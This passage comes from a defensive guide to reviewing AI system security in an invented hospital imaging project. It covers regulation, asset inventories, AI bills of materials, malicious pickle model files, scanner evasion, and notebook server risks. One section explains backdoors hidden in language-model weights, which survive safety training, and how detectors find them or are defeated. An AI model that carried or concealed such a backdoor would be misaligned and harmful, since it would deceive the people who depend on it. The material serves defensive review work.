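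The Act, adopted in 2024, set this duty to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Because the dates may have changed, anyone planning around them would need to check the Act's current text.

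The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours of learning of them. Most other duties, including secure default settings, start on 11 December 2027. Regulated medical devices are exempt, and so is most open-source software that its makers publish without a commercial purpose. A hospital therefore can't rely on this law to make a research project release its software with login turned on by default.

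ETSI, a European standards organisation, published baseline security requirements for AI in April 2025 and later turned them into a European Standard, EN 304 223. The requirements follow a voluntary British code of practice and set out 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. Under these principles, institutions should track their assets, document their data and models, and test a system before releasing it. The standard may be more useful than NIST's drafts to a reviewer who wants one finished document that deals directly with models and data. It is voluntary, and following it does not by itself prove compliance with Article 15.

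### Who is bound by what

The answer varies by institution, and often by the data involved:

| Institution | Main duties in the United States | Main duties in the European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government agency | Federal security law, the Risk Management Framework and the SP 800-53 baselines | NIS2, a general cybersecurity law, for central government |
| Hospital | HIPAA, the health privacy law, which requires a risk analysis for electronic patient data | NIS2 for most medium and large providers, and the AI Act for high-risk systems |
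| University | Duties that come with particular data, grants and contracts | NIS2 if national law extends it to universities; the AI Act exempts systems built solely for research |
| Private firm | Rules for its industry and terms in its contracts | NIS2 in listed industries, the Cyber Resilience Act for products it sells, and the AI Act for high-risk systems |

In the EU, data protection law also requires all four to secure personal data appropriately.

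SP 800-47 is recommended guidance, even for US agencies. But Dempsey and colleagues note that OMB Circular A-130, a government-wide policy, requires agreements when an agency's system connects to one that a contractor or other body runs on the government's behalf. A university that runs a database for an agency may therefore have to sign an interconnection security agreement. National-security systems follow separate rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Executive Order 14409 set a deadline of 2 July 2026 for prioritising the cybersecurity of those systems and Defense Department systems.

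The agent guidance, NIST's profile and *Deploying AI Systems Securely* are voluntary for hospitals, universities and firms unless a contract, funder or insurer requires them.

If the hospital in the example were in the United States, connecting the AI system could change its legal obligations. HIPAA does not protect properly de-identified scans, and the laboratory's copies might have met that standard, which requires more than deleting names. Once the system receives current patients' scans straight from the archive, it handles identifiable records, and the hospital has to include it in its risk analysis. The hospital could use SP 800-47 for that analysis or design its own procedure.

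## How do reviewers find everything the system contains?

Reviewers start with an asset inventory, which lists everything in the system that needs protection or that someone could attack, with an owner for each item. If a server isn't on the list, nobody will test it. A list of machines and installed programs may satisfy NIST's control CM-8, but it is not enough for an AI system.

### From boundary to list

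Reviewers can draw the system's boundary by following one piece of data until its effects leave the system. In the hospital group's laboratory, a CT scan arrives on an encrypted drive and goes into the dataset store. A radiologist outlines the nodules on it, and the training job uses the outlines to train a new model, which then marks up other patients' scans. Every machine that stores or changes the scan belongs inside the boundary. The image archive and the login directory stay outside because other people run them, but each link to them needs an entry in the inventory.

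Inside the boundary, reviewers look for nine kinds of asset:

- **Models**, including old versions in the registry and any downloaded model that the group started from.
- **Datasets**, including extra copies and the corrections that users send back.
- **Notebooks**, meaning both the servers and the saved files, which can contain passwords or patient data.
- **Services and ports.** A port is a numbered channel on which a machine accepts connections, and one machine may run a dozen services on different ports.
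- **Libraries**, the ready-made code that the system's programs use, along with the further libraries that this code needs.
- **Containers**, packages that bundle a program with the files it needs to run.
- **Accounts**, both for people and for programs such as the training job.
- **Keys**, including passwords and tokens. The inventory records where each key is and what it opens, but never the key itself.
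- **Outside connections**, including automatic downloads of models and updates.

In their draft profile, Megas and colleagues give data inventories and data-flow maps the highest priority for securing AI systems, ahead of lists of software and hardware. They also recommend recording how a training program alters data in memory, since the stored dataset doesn't show those changes. They warn that AI features inside purchased products can be hard to spot. For instance, a scan viewer on a radiologist's workstation might send images to a model that the hospital has never listed.

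For each item, reviewers record its owner, version, source and data sensitivity, and who can reach it. The owner should be a named person who can answer questions and switch the item off. The version must be exact enough to check against security notices. Reviewers should test who can reach a service, because its owner may know only who is supposed to use it.

Some entries will remain unknown. In its *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), CISA asks anyone compiling a software list to state whether missing information is unknown to them or deliberately withheld. The same rule suits the whole inventory, because a blank could also mean that nobody has looked yet.

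### What each way of looking misses

Reviewers have five main ways to find assets:

| Method | What it finds well | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking the owners | Purposes, datasets and planned links | Anything they have forgotten or never knew about |
| Scanning the network from inside | Services that accept connections at that moment | Services that are off, behind a firewall or open only to their own machine |
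| Searching code and settings | Libraries, stored keys and the addresses of other systems | Programs that someone starts by typing a command, and machines outside the search |
| Reading cloud records | Rented machines, storage and models | Laboratory machines, and cloud accounts or regions that nobody searched |
| Watching network traffic | Services in use, even briefly, and outside connections | Idle services, and traffic that doesn't pass the monitoring point |

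*Understanding Passive and Active Service Discovery* (Bartlett, Heidemann and Papadopoulos, 2007) compared scanning for servers with watching network traffic at the University of Southern California in 2006. The study covered five common kinds of service, such as web servers and databases, at 16,130 addresses. One scan found 1,707 servers. Twelve hours of traffic revealed only 327, because most servers were idle, but 41 of those 327 did not appear in the scan. Some may have started after the scan, and others may have been behind firewalls that blocked it.

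Repeated scans still missed some servers. Over 18 days, scanning and monitoring together found servers at 2,960 addresses, but 186 of these (6.3%) did not appear in any of the 35 scans. The monitoring equipment was on the university's link to the internet, so it could not detect servers that only people on campus used. The percentages are twenty years old and would differ today, but idle servers, firewalls and short-lived services still cause the same problems.

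Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, studied AI agents that employees run on work computers without approval. On one Windows workstation, they compared Claude Code, a commercial programming agent, with a short Python script that behaved similarly. Claude Code left evidence in all six places they examined, including installation records, settings and usage history. The script left only a network connection and a command shell, both visible only while it ran. A software inventory would have shown only Python. About one scan in three caught an agent that ran intermittently.

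Network logs would not have been enough either. Canale and Soulis point out that the logs may show a connection to an AI service but not which program opened it, so an approved application and a home-made script look the same.

Cloud records can reveal models that nobody declared. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes a query of an Amazon cloud account that found four active models. One was a custom classifier in live use, with no entry in the organisation's register and no accountable owner. The account was apparently a demonstration, so we can't infer from it how common such models are.

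Every method in the table can miss a notebook server that a student starts by hand at 1 p.m. and stops at 5 p.m. The student's supervisor may not know about it. A daily scan at a random hour has a one-in-six chance of catching a four-hour session, and only about a 60% chance of catching at least one of five such sessions on different days. A scan that always runs at night will never find the server. Cloud records don't cover a laboratory machine, and a traffic monitor on the internet link won't capture the traffic of a student working from the next room.

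Searching the machine's disk may be the best way to find a server that has stopped, because notebook files and command histories often remain. Reviewers can also scan at different times on working days and ask people what they start by hand rather than what servers they run.

*A Taxonomy for Contrasting Industrial Control Systems Asset Discovery Tools* (2022) warns that scans of industrial networks can overload control devices or make them stop. A hospital has reason to be similarly careful with older medical equipment, so the reviewers should consult the people who maintain it before scanning beyond the laboratory.

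### The hospital's inventory

Here are seven rows from the inventory of the invented hospital system:

| Item | Owner | Version | Source | Data sensitivity | Who can reach it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nodule-outlining model | Lead data scientist | Weekly version of 27 November 2026 | Public model, trained further on hospital scans | May reproduce parts of patients' scans | Registry users and the serving machine |
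| Dataset store | Head of the project | Copy of 20 November 2026 | Image archive, by encrypted drive | Patients' scans with names removed | Labelling server, notebook server and training job |
| Scan-labelling server | Research radiologist | MONAI Label 0.8.5 | Open-source project | Shows scans and saves outlines | Any machine on the laboratory network |
| Serving container | Lead data scientist | Unknown for three libraries | Public container, with libraries added by hand | Handles each new scan | Radiologists' workstations |
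| Registry key on the serving machine | Lead data scientist | Issued in March 2025, no expiry date | Model registry | Allows its holder to replace the model | Anyone with an administrator account on that machine |
| Link to the image archive | Archive manager | Planned | Hospital IT department | Identifiable scans from fifteen years | All six parts, if the hospital grants the request |
| Second notebook server | Doctoral student | Unknown | Installed by the student on the training machine | Can read the whole dataset store | Any machine on the laboratory network; login not yet checked |

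The group forgot to declare the second notebook server. The hospital's scan also missed it, because the scan runs on Sunday nights and the student starts the server only on some afternoons, when the main server is busy. A reviewer found notebook files on the training machine, where the group had declared no notebook server, and asked who had made them.

The group already needs to act on several rows. Version 0.8.5 of MONAI Label contains the flaw that attackers exploited in September, so the group needs to install 0.8.8 or later and look for signs of a break-in. The serving machine only needs to read models, but its key also allows it to replace them. The request to connect all six parts to the archive would also connect the training machine, where the student's server runs.

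### The SBOM for AI

Reviewers can fill in some rows of the inventory from a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. When someone announces a vulnerability in a library, the hospital can search its SBOMs for that library instead of asking every research group. An SBOM for AI also lists the models and datasets and where they came from.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies, published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. It sets out 50 voluntary fields in seven clusters. In its announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency ANSSI expects the fields to change as the technology develops.

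| Cluster | Main fields |
| --- | --- |
| Metadata | Author, version and date of the list; the tool and format used; a digital signature; how components depend on one another |
| System-level properties | Name, producer and version; components; data flows, including outside services; how the system uses data; intended application |
| Models | Name, identifier, version and producer; hash; the earlier model it came from; training methods; known limitations; licence |
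| Dataset properties | Name, identifier and hash; origin and processing; content; sensitivity; licence |
| Infrastructure | Software needed to run the system; a link to a list of its hardware |
| Security properties | Protections in place; certifications; links to the producer's security contact and to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | Measures of security, such as resistance to manipulation; uptime and response time |

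These fields add to the general minimum elements that CISA and partner agencies published on 29 July 2026. They comprise 17 fields for all software, of which nine describe the list itself and eight describe each component, such as its name, version, producer and hash. None is specific to AI, and the document refers readers to the G7 document for those fields.

An AI system needs both a general software bill of materials (SBOM) and the G7 fields. The general rules allow an SBOM to leave out files that contain no code, so a list could follow them and still omit a dataset. The G7 fields cover datasets, but they don't replace a full list of libraries. CISA wants that list to include every component at every depth, so it must also name the libraries that other libraries depend on.

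CISA says two formats are widely used, CycloneDX and SPDX. In CycloneDX, a model is a component of the type "machine-learning-model". *Minimum Elements*, a developer's first mapping of an earlier German discussion paper, places training methods in the model card attached to that component and lists each dataset as a "data" component. SPDX version 3 introduced separate profiles for AI and datasets, and lets an author link a model to a dataset with the relationship "trained on". Older SPDX tools may be unable to read these entries, so reviewers should check the version before they ask a supplier for a file.

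If a hospital buys an imaging product, a general SBOM may already exist. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) explains that since March 2023, US law has required companies to include one when they apply to market a "cyber device", a legal category of medical device. The research group built its own system, so it will probably have to produce the SBOM itself.

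Even a perfect SBOM for AI would fill only part of the inventory. None of its 50 fields records which employee is responsible for a machine, where its keys are or who can reach it from the hospital network. The working group considered a field for how independently an AI system can act, which would help reviewers judge how much damage a takeover could do, but left it out.

### How complete the lists are in practice

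CISA wants institutions to be able to rule out a new vulnerability if the affected component isn't on their list. The available studies suggest that reviewers can't yet rely on a component's absence from the list, at least when common tools generate it.

Tools that list a system's software components find a much larger share of them in some programming languages than in others. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested several tools on the same kinds of project. Syft listed 100% of the components in Rust projects but only 44% in JavaScript projects, and Trivy listed 84% and 33%, respectively.

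Most AI research code is in Python, and tools that list a system's components perform poorly on it. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) compared the output of four tools with lists that its researchers had made by hand. On Python projects, GitHub's tool found an average of 57% of the real components, and only 34% of the components it listed were correct. It gave the right version for 22% of the components it identified correctly. A wrong version can lead reviewers to miss a known flaw or raise a false alarm.

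Python projects often name their libraries in a file called requirements.txt. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) found that the scanning tools Syft and Trivy listed only the libraries that this file named with an exact version. If a researcher writes just the name of a library, these tools leave out that library and everything it depends on. Reviewers can avoid much of this problem by listing what is installed on the running machine rather than what the project's files request.

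Manually installed software causes a similar problem in containers. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 3,500 public containers in which 51% held at least one manually installed package. Well-known SBOM tools missed 30% to 70% of these installations. The three unknown libraries in the hospital's serving container are therefore not unusual.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), the largest study of AI bills of materials, measures whether their fields are filled in. The study used a free tool from OWASP, a software security organisation, to generate CycloneDX lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The lists scored 54 out of 100 on average, and the best scored below 69. Every list received all 20 points for basic structure, so the average makes the lists look more informative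 than they are.

Erfan and colleagues found a licence in 73% of the lists and a dataset in 39%. Nearly every list had something in the description field, but only 211 (0.2%) had a meaningful description. Eleven fields, including intended use, were empty in every list. The generator probably missed information about intended use, since it seems unlikely that none of the models' authors had written about it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction method may have affected the results.

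Two smaller efforts tried to produce better lists. *AIGen* (2026) used project records and a language model to fill in 124 fields for eight small open-source projects. Its researchers rated 91% of the entries perfect or good, but they were grading their own tool. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes a trial at a large software company, where automatic methods could fill in 40% of the fields for other developers' models. Someone had to research the remaining fields or leave them unknown.

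There seems to be no large study comparing AI component lists with what the systems contain. A completed dataset field, for example, shows what the model's publisher declared, but the publisher may have used other data as well. The hospital group can describe its own scans accurately but may have to enter "unknown" for the public model it started from.

### Estimating what is still missing

If reviewers have two lists made in different ways, they can estimate how much is missing from both. Ecologists use the same method to count animals: they mark and release some, then see how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. With n1 items on one list, n2 on the other and m on both, the estimated total is:

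N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

In an invented example, owners declare 20 services, a scan finds 18, and 15 appear on both lists. The scan therefore found 75% of the declared services (15 of 20). If it also found 75% of all services, the total is 24 (18 ÷ 0.75). The two lists together contain 23 different services (20 + 18 − 15), so about one is missing.

With such small numbers, the result is only a rough guide. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, which estimates unrecorded cases from two medical databases, uses a version of the formula that adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. Here it gives 21 × 19 / 16 − 1, or 23.9. The upper end of the usual 95% margin of error is about 26, so three missing services would not be surprising.

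The formula also gives a lower detection rate for the scan at the University of Southern California. Bartlett and colleagues credited their single scan with finding 98% of the servers because they treated the 1,748 servers on the combined list as the full total. The scan found 1,707 servers and the other list had 327, with 286 on both, so the estimated total is 1,707 × 327 / 286, or about 1,952. By that estimate, the scan found only 87% of the servers. This figure is also approximate, since some servers may have started after the scan.

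The method works only if the set of services stays the same while reviewers make the lists, and if they can match entries between lists. An owner may write "labelling server" where the scan shows only an address and a port. If the reviewers missed three of the 15 matches, the estimate would rise from 24 to 30.

It also assumes that the lists are independent, which is harder to ensure. Suppose six more services accept connections only from their own machine, and their owners have forgotten them because they start automatically. Neither list includes them, so all three counts stay the same and the estimate is still 24, but the true total is 30.

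Two lists can also partly share a blind spot. A busy, well-known server is likely to appear on both lists, and an obscure one on neither. The overlap m is then larger than it would be by chance, and because the estimate divides by m, it comes out too low. If the most careful owners declare everything but also run firewalls that block the scan, the overlap can be too small and the estimate too high.

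With only two lists, reviewers can't test for this dependence, as *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* explains. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for that reason. As a third list, the hospital's reviewers could add several weeks of traffic from inside the laboratory network, which might well show the student's notebook server in use. The owners hadn't declared that server and the Sunday scan had missed it, so comparing those two lists couldn't have revealed it.

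## How can a model file be checked before it is loaded?

Reviewers first need to know the file's format, because some formats let a file run code on the machine that opens it. The hospital group in the earlier example started with a model from a public site, so whoever uploaded that file could have put code in it to run on the hospital's machines.

### What loading does

Python's built-in pickle format can save almost any object to disk. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python carries them out when someone loads the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that these instructions can import and call nearly any Python function. Complicated models need this flexibility, but an attacker can use it to read files or start programs with the permissions of whoever loads the model. PyTorch, a popular library for building models, packs pickle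 data into files with endings such as .pt and .bin, so the word "pickle" may not appear in the file name.

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. A safetensors file stores only numbers and their labels. GGUF and ONNX, two other common formats, also avoid pickle's open-ended instructions.

| Format | What loading does | What reviewers still have to check |
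| --- | --- | --- |
| Pickle | Carries out instructions that can call almost any Python function | Everything, as for a program from a stranger |
| Safetensors | Reads numbers and labels | The separate code that builds the model |
| GGUF | Reads numbers, labels and settings, usually for a language model | Whether the loader is up to date |
| ONNX | Reads numbers and a description of the calculation, and builds it from predefined operations | Any unusual operations, extra files or extra code |

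Kellas and colleagues note that an attacker could abuse some ONNX operations in particular settings, but they knew of no real attack that had.

Pickle seems to be less common among new models. Kellas and colleagues found it in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories, all created between July 2025 and June 2026. The second sample excludes older repositories, which people still download, so the two figures don't show how fast pickle is disappearing. One pickle file in the newer sample had 7.2 million downloads a month.

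### A safe format still needs a sound loader

In May 2026, Cyera disclosed a flaw in the code Ollama uses to read GGUF files. A GGUF file lists the size of each of its parts. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the flaw's official record, Ollama versions before 0.17.1 did not check these sizes against the file's actual length. If a file listed more data than it contained, Ollama could read into neighbouring memory and copy its contents, such as keys, into the model it was producing.

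The file needed no hidden code for this, so a scanner that looks for code would have found nothing. The fix makes Ollama check the declared size before it reads the data. For anyone who could not update immediately, MITRE advised accepting connections only from a trusted network interface, requiring a login and restricting outbound access. According to Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default, but the official record lists the default as the local address, 127.0.0.1.

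A loader can also run code that the file format is meant to exclude. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Keras, another model-building library. A file in Keras's supposedly safe format could run an attacker's code during loading, even with the library's "safe mode" on. Hugging Face added a detection rule after the disclosure, but other scanners on its site still missed such files weeks later.

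Digregorio and colleagues also point out that a file of numbers is useless without code that defines the model's structure and prepares its inputs. Publishers distribute that code separately, and an attacker can tamper with it too, so the reviewer needs to inspect it along with the model file.

### Source, hash and signature

Before anyone opens the file, the reviewer records its exact repository, version and download date, and computes its hash to detect later changes. The repository, version and date also go into the SBOM for AI.

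The hash has to be stored where an intruder can't alter it. In the hospital's inventory, the serving machine has a registry key that can be used to replace the model. A thief with that key could put a pickle file with hidden code in the registry, and the serving machine would run the code the next time it loaded the model. If the registry also held the only copy of the hash, the thief could replace both. This is a good reason to follow the NSA's advice to keep hashes in a separate vault. Because the group trains a new model every week, it would have to record a new hash each time, and the serving machine would have to check the file against that hash before loading it.

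A digital signature adds evidence about who published the file. The publisher signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the file has not changed since the key's holder signed it. The reviewer also needs a reliable way to confirm whose key it is, since an attacker who took over the page hosting the file could have posted their own public key there.

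A valid signature mainly rules out tampering between the publisher and the hospital. It doesn't show that the model is harmless, because a criminal can sign a malicious file with their own key, and an honest publisher can sign a model without knowing that someone corrupted its training data. If the publisher hasn't signed the model, the reviewer knows only which account uploaded it.

### Replacing pickle

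Many publishers offer a safetensors copy of their models, and the reviewer should normally use it. Kellas and colleagues found that publishers often keep the pickle version alongside it for older software. It is sensible to delete the pickle version and confirm which file the program opens.

If a model is available only as a pickle file, the reviewer can convert it to another format, but this ordinarily requires loading the file. The reviewer should therefore scan the file first and convert it on an isolated machine.

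A restricted loader reduces the danger by limiting which functions a model file can call. PyTorch's "weights-only" mode, the default since version 2.6, allows only functions on a short list. In a test by Kellas and colleagues, it stopped all 84 malicious models but also refused 95 of 252 harmless ones. Their own tool, PickleBall, examines a library's source code to work out which functions its models need. It also stopped all 84 malicious models, and refused 51 harmless ones. An attacker might still combine permitted functions into something harmful, though Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack.

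Some libraries, such as the text-analysis library flair, switch off the protection so that these refusals don't stop their models from loading. Even if the hospital has a recent version of PyTorch, a reviewer still has to search the code for places where someone has disabled the protection.

### What scanners catch

Most model scanners read a file's instructions without running them, and compare the functions it calls with lists of dangerous or permitted ones. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) used the 336 models from the PickleBall study to compare four such scanners with ModelShield, their own tool, which runs each model and records what it does to the machine. They then ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites in spring 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face.

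| Scanner | Missed, of 84 malicious models | False alarms, of 252 harmless models | Detected, of the 41 found on Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 | 12 |
| PickleScan | 5 | 16 | 23 |
| ModelAudit | 2 | 91 | 38 |
| Fickling | 82 | 252 | 33 |
| ModelShield | 37 | 0 | 41 |

ModelShield's perfect score in the last column means little, because ModelShield itself found those 41 models. PickleScan's drop is more informative, from 94% of the malicious models in the older collection to only 56% of the newly found ones. The likely reason, according to Digregorio and colleagues, is that the older models had been public for some time and the scanners' makers had already updated their lists to cover them.

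Fickling's results vary because it could not read the archives that PyTorch uses, which were common in the first collection. A malicious file can go undetected if the scanner can't read it. In tests by Qin and colleagues on 1,051 models, ModelScan completed its analysis of only 79.3%. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face labelled two malicious test files "Safe" when none of its scanners supported their format. The site's warnings can also be wrong. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files that it had labelled "unsafe" in their sample of popular repositories and found them all harmless.

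False alarms matter a lot when malicious files are rare. Ali and Case ran all four conventional scanners on 10,000 of the models from public sites. At least one scanner flagged 565 of them, but only eight were malicious. A reviewer who investigated every alarm would have examined about 70 harmless models for each malicious one, and would probably have stopped paying attention long before finishing. ModelShield found five of the eight, so its total of 41 is probably too low.

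Qin and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by looking at how a file uses a function. Their scanner, DITTO, follows the loading instructions without carrying out the risky ones, and a language model then judges the file's purpose. It caught all 92 malicious models in their collection and wrongly flagged an average of seven out of 959 harmless ones. With a different language model, it missed 24 of the 92, mostly obvious demonstrations that did no real damage. These results are very good, but the tool's developers assembled the collection themselves.

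Attackers can evade a scanner by using a harmful function that isn't on its list, or by packaging a file so that the loader can open it but the scanner can't. They can also check a file with the public scanners before uploading it. Ali and Case tested 29 evasion methods that other researchers had published, and none of the four conventional scanners detected all of them. ModelShield detected all 29, because these methods disguise the file without changing what it does when it runs.

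### How common malicious models are

The 41 models are about one in 2,600 of the Hugging Face models that Ali and Case examined. Digregorio and colleagues found 23 among 77,974 model files from the same site, or about one in 3,400. They monitored those files only during loading, so they may have missed harmful code that runs only when someone uses the model, as it did in 19 of Ali and Case's 41.

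Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 models as real-world malware. One gave an outsider a command line on the victim's machine, and people downloaded it 108 times in three days before ModelShield flagged it. It was presented as a language model that needed about 300 megabytes, but its file was only 10 kilobytes, so checking the file size would have given people a reason to stop. The other collected information about the machine, including settings in which programs often store keys, and sent it out.

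Even if malicious models are rare, one can do serious harm if it runs on a machine that holds patients' scans. The group also did not pick its model at random, so the average rate is weak evidence of that model's risk.

### Loading the file in isolation

After scanning, the reviewer loads the model on a separate machine that has no network access, keys or patient data and that staff can erase afterwards. The reviewer then gives the model test inputs and records which files it opens, which programs it starts and whether it tries to connect to anything. An imaging model should not need to read a password file or open a command line.

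Digregorio and colleagues turned this idea into a tool called RE-MOAT. For each stage, such as loading a PyTorch model, it has a list of 4 to 21 expected kinds of action and reports anything else. All 23 Hugging Face models it flagged proved to be malicious. Such tools take little time to run. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model.

This check misses code that doesn't run during the test. Of the 37 malicious models that ModelShield missed in the older collection, five needed software that Ali and Case had not installed, and four contained code for Windows while the test machine ran Linux. The test machine should therefore resemble the one that will run the model.

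Another 23 of the 37 ran but did nothing harmful, and 16 of these only printed a message. Researchers disagree about whether to count such files as malicious. RE-MOAT missed 26.2% of the malicious models when Digregorio and colleagues used the collection's original labels with slight adjustments. It missed none after they reclassified 21 models as harmless. An institution has reason to refuse any file that runs unexpected code, even if the code only prints "hello", because the publisher could just as easily have written something worse.

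Isolation can also hide part of an attack. If hidden code has to download the rest, the reviewer will see the failed connection but not what would have followed. Code can also wait for a certain date or stay inactive when it detects monitoring, and RE-MOAT has no specific defence against these tactics.

### Behaviour hidden in the weights

None of these checks examines what the model has learned. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model file from a backdoor in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. For example, a language model might write unsafe code only when a request includes a certain phrase. An imaging model could, in principle, miss nodules on scans that have a particular mark.

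A backdoor of this kind contains no program code for a scanner to find, and it survives conversion to safetensors because it is part of the weights. An accuracy test will probably miss it unless the test data includes the trigger. Further training may not remove it either. Microsoft cites experiments by the AI company Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, and the hospital can't assume that training on its own scans would work better.

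Microsoft's scanner looks for backdoors in a language model by getting the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, which may include the trigger, and then testing likely phrases. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one in five would still raise no false alarms about 5% of the time.

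The scanner works less well when the attacker's output varies, and some triggers are topics rather than phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic assumption on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional world. Of the 512 texts the model wrote freely, only one had anything to do with the backdoor.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 language models with backdoors and assumed that the reviewer knows which bad behaviour to look for. The most successful method tried some 24,000 possible triggers and ranked them by how often they caused that behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. However, the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, and an actual reviewer could not be sure that their list included it.

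Checking a model is easier if the reviewer has a trusted earlier version and can examine what changed. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of the changes in the weights. The language model flagged 40 of 47 models with a backdoor that made generated code contact the wrong web address, and 7 of 320 clean models. It found none of 48 backdoors in adapters, which are small add-ons that change how a model behaves, but it found 41 of them when it read a comparison of the two versions' outputs instead.

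At that false-alarm rate, a reviewer who checked 1,000 updates, one of them with such a backdoor, could expect about 22 false alarms and would have an 85% chance of catching the backdoor. Bulut used a very small model and did not test the method against attackers who know about it.

Comparing a model with an earlier version could make a backdoor much easier to find. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several ways of making this comparison. Their best method placed a word that identified the backdoor among its first ten results in 11 of 12 tests. But an attacker could use one technique to hide a backdoor from methods that compare weights, or another to hide it from methods that compare outputs or internal activity. No single method withstood both techniques. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*,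 recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases on small models, but also reported two ways to defeat the method.

If a backdoor detector reports a trigger, a reviewer can test the finding by putting that trigger in a prompt. A negative result shows only that one method did not find one kind of backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that, in theory, an attacker can make a backdoor undetectable, so no detector can find them all.

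These experiments all used language models, and Microsoft has not tested its scanner on models that also handle images. The hospital therefore can't use the results to clear its nodule model. It can instead choose a publisher it has reason to trust, restrict who can replace the file, and have radiologists read each original scan before they look at the model's outline.

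## What makes notebook servers risky, and how are they checked?

A notebook server, unlike a model file, has to run whatever code its users type, so its safety depends on who can reach it, which account the code runs under, and what that account can access.

### From the browser to the kernel

The user works in a web browser on a notebook, a document that mixes text, blocks of code and their results. When the user runs a block, the browser sends the code to the server. The server passes it to a kernel, a separate program that runs code in one language, such as Python or R, and the results come back the same way. The browser page also offers a file browser and a terminal, a window for typing commands to the operating system.

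Notebook code and terminals normally run under the account of the person who started the server. If a doctoral student starts it, notebook code can open every file the student can open and reach every machine the student's programs can reach. Anyone else who gets past the login can do the same. Jupyter's documentation advises treating permission to use a kernel or a terminal as roughly equal to having every other permission. Switching off the terminal alone therefore adds little protection, because notebook code can usually run the same commands.

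Jupyter can also give users separate permissions to read files, change them or run code. By default, everyone who logs in may do everything. Separate permissions are useful for a colleague who only needs to read notebooks, but they hardly restrict anyone who is allowed to run code.

Milligan (2018) writes in *Jupyter as Common Technology Platform for Interactive HPC Services* that the notebook server's design rests on "the assumption of a local user". An unmodified server accepts connections only from its own machine and gives its users the same permissions as the person who started it. The server generates a secret token when it starts, which keeps out other people on that machine. According to Jupyter's older documentation, token login became the default only with version 4.3 of the notebook program. This design is reasonable for one person at one computer, since the notebook gives them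 no permissions they didn't already have.

Research institutions often need a different setup. Milligan, who worked at the Minnesota Supercomputing Institute, notes that users there are seldom near the machine that does the computing, that it may be on a restricted network, and that the institution may want everyone to use a central login. If someone simply opens the server to the network, the token may be the only thing keeping strangers out. Jupyter also prints the token as part of a web address, so anyone who copies that address into a chat message reveals the token.

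### Where the flaws are

Jiang, Pressato and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem*, looked for problems both in notebook documents and in the software that serves them. To study the documents, they collected 8,647 notebooks from the 376 active software projects among the 1,000 most popular public Jupyter repositories on GitHub, and another 1,038 from Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. They then examined 230 bugs by hand and found many ordinary mistakes, such as wrong file paths and incompatible library versions, but no security issues.

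For the software, the researchers collected 40,962 code changes from 156 repositories belonging to the three main organisations that develop Jupyter's servers. A keyword search of the developers' descriptions found 400 changes that might concern security. A language model matched 323 of these to known types of weakness, and the researchers checked the matches themselves. Most of the 323 were automatic scan reports from a single repository, which left 62 real security changes.

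Of these, 19 concerned protections that didn't work properly, and 14 of those involved cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a logged-in user's browser send commands to the server without the user's knowledge. Another 17 concerned access control, including parts of a server that responded without requiring a login. Jiang and colleagues found much the same pattern in 60 CVE reports from 2015 to 2024, where most of the flaws rated high or critical involved web security or access control.

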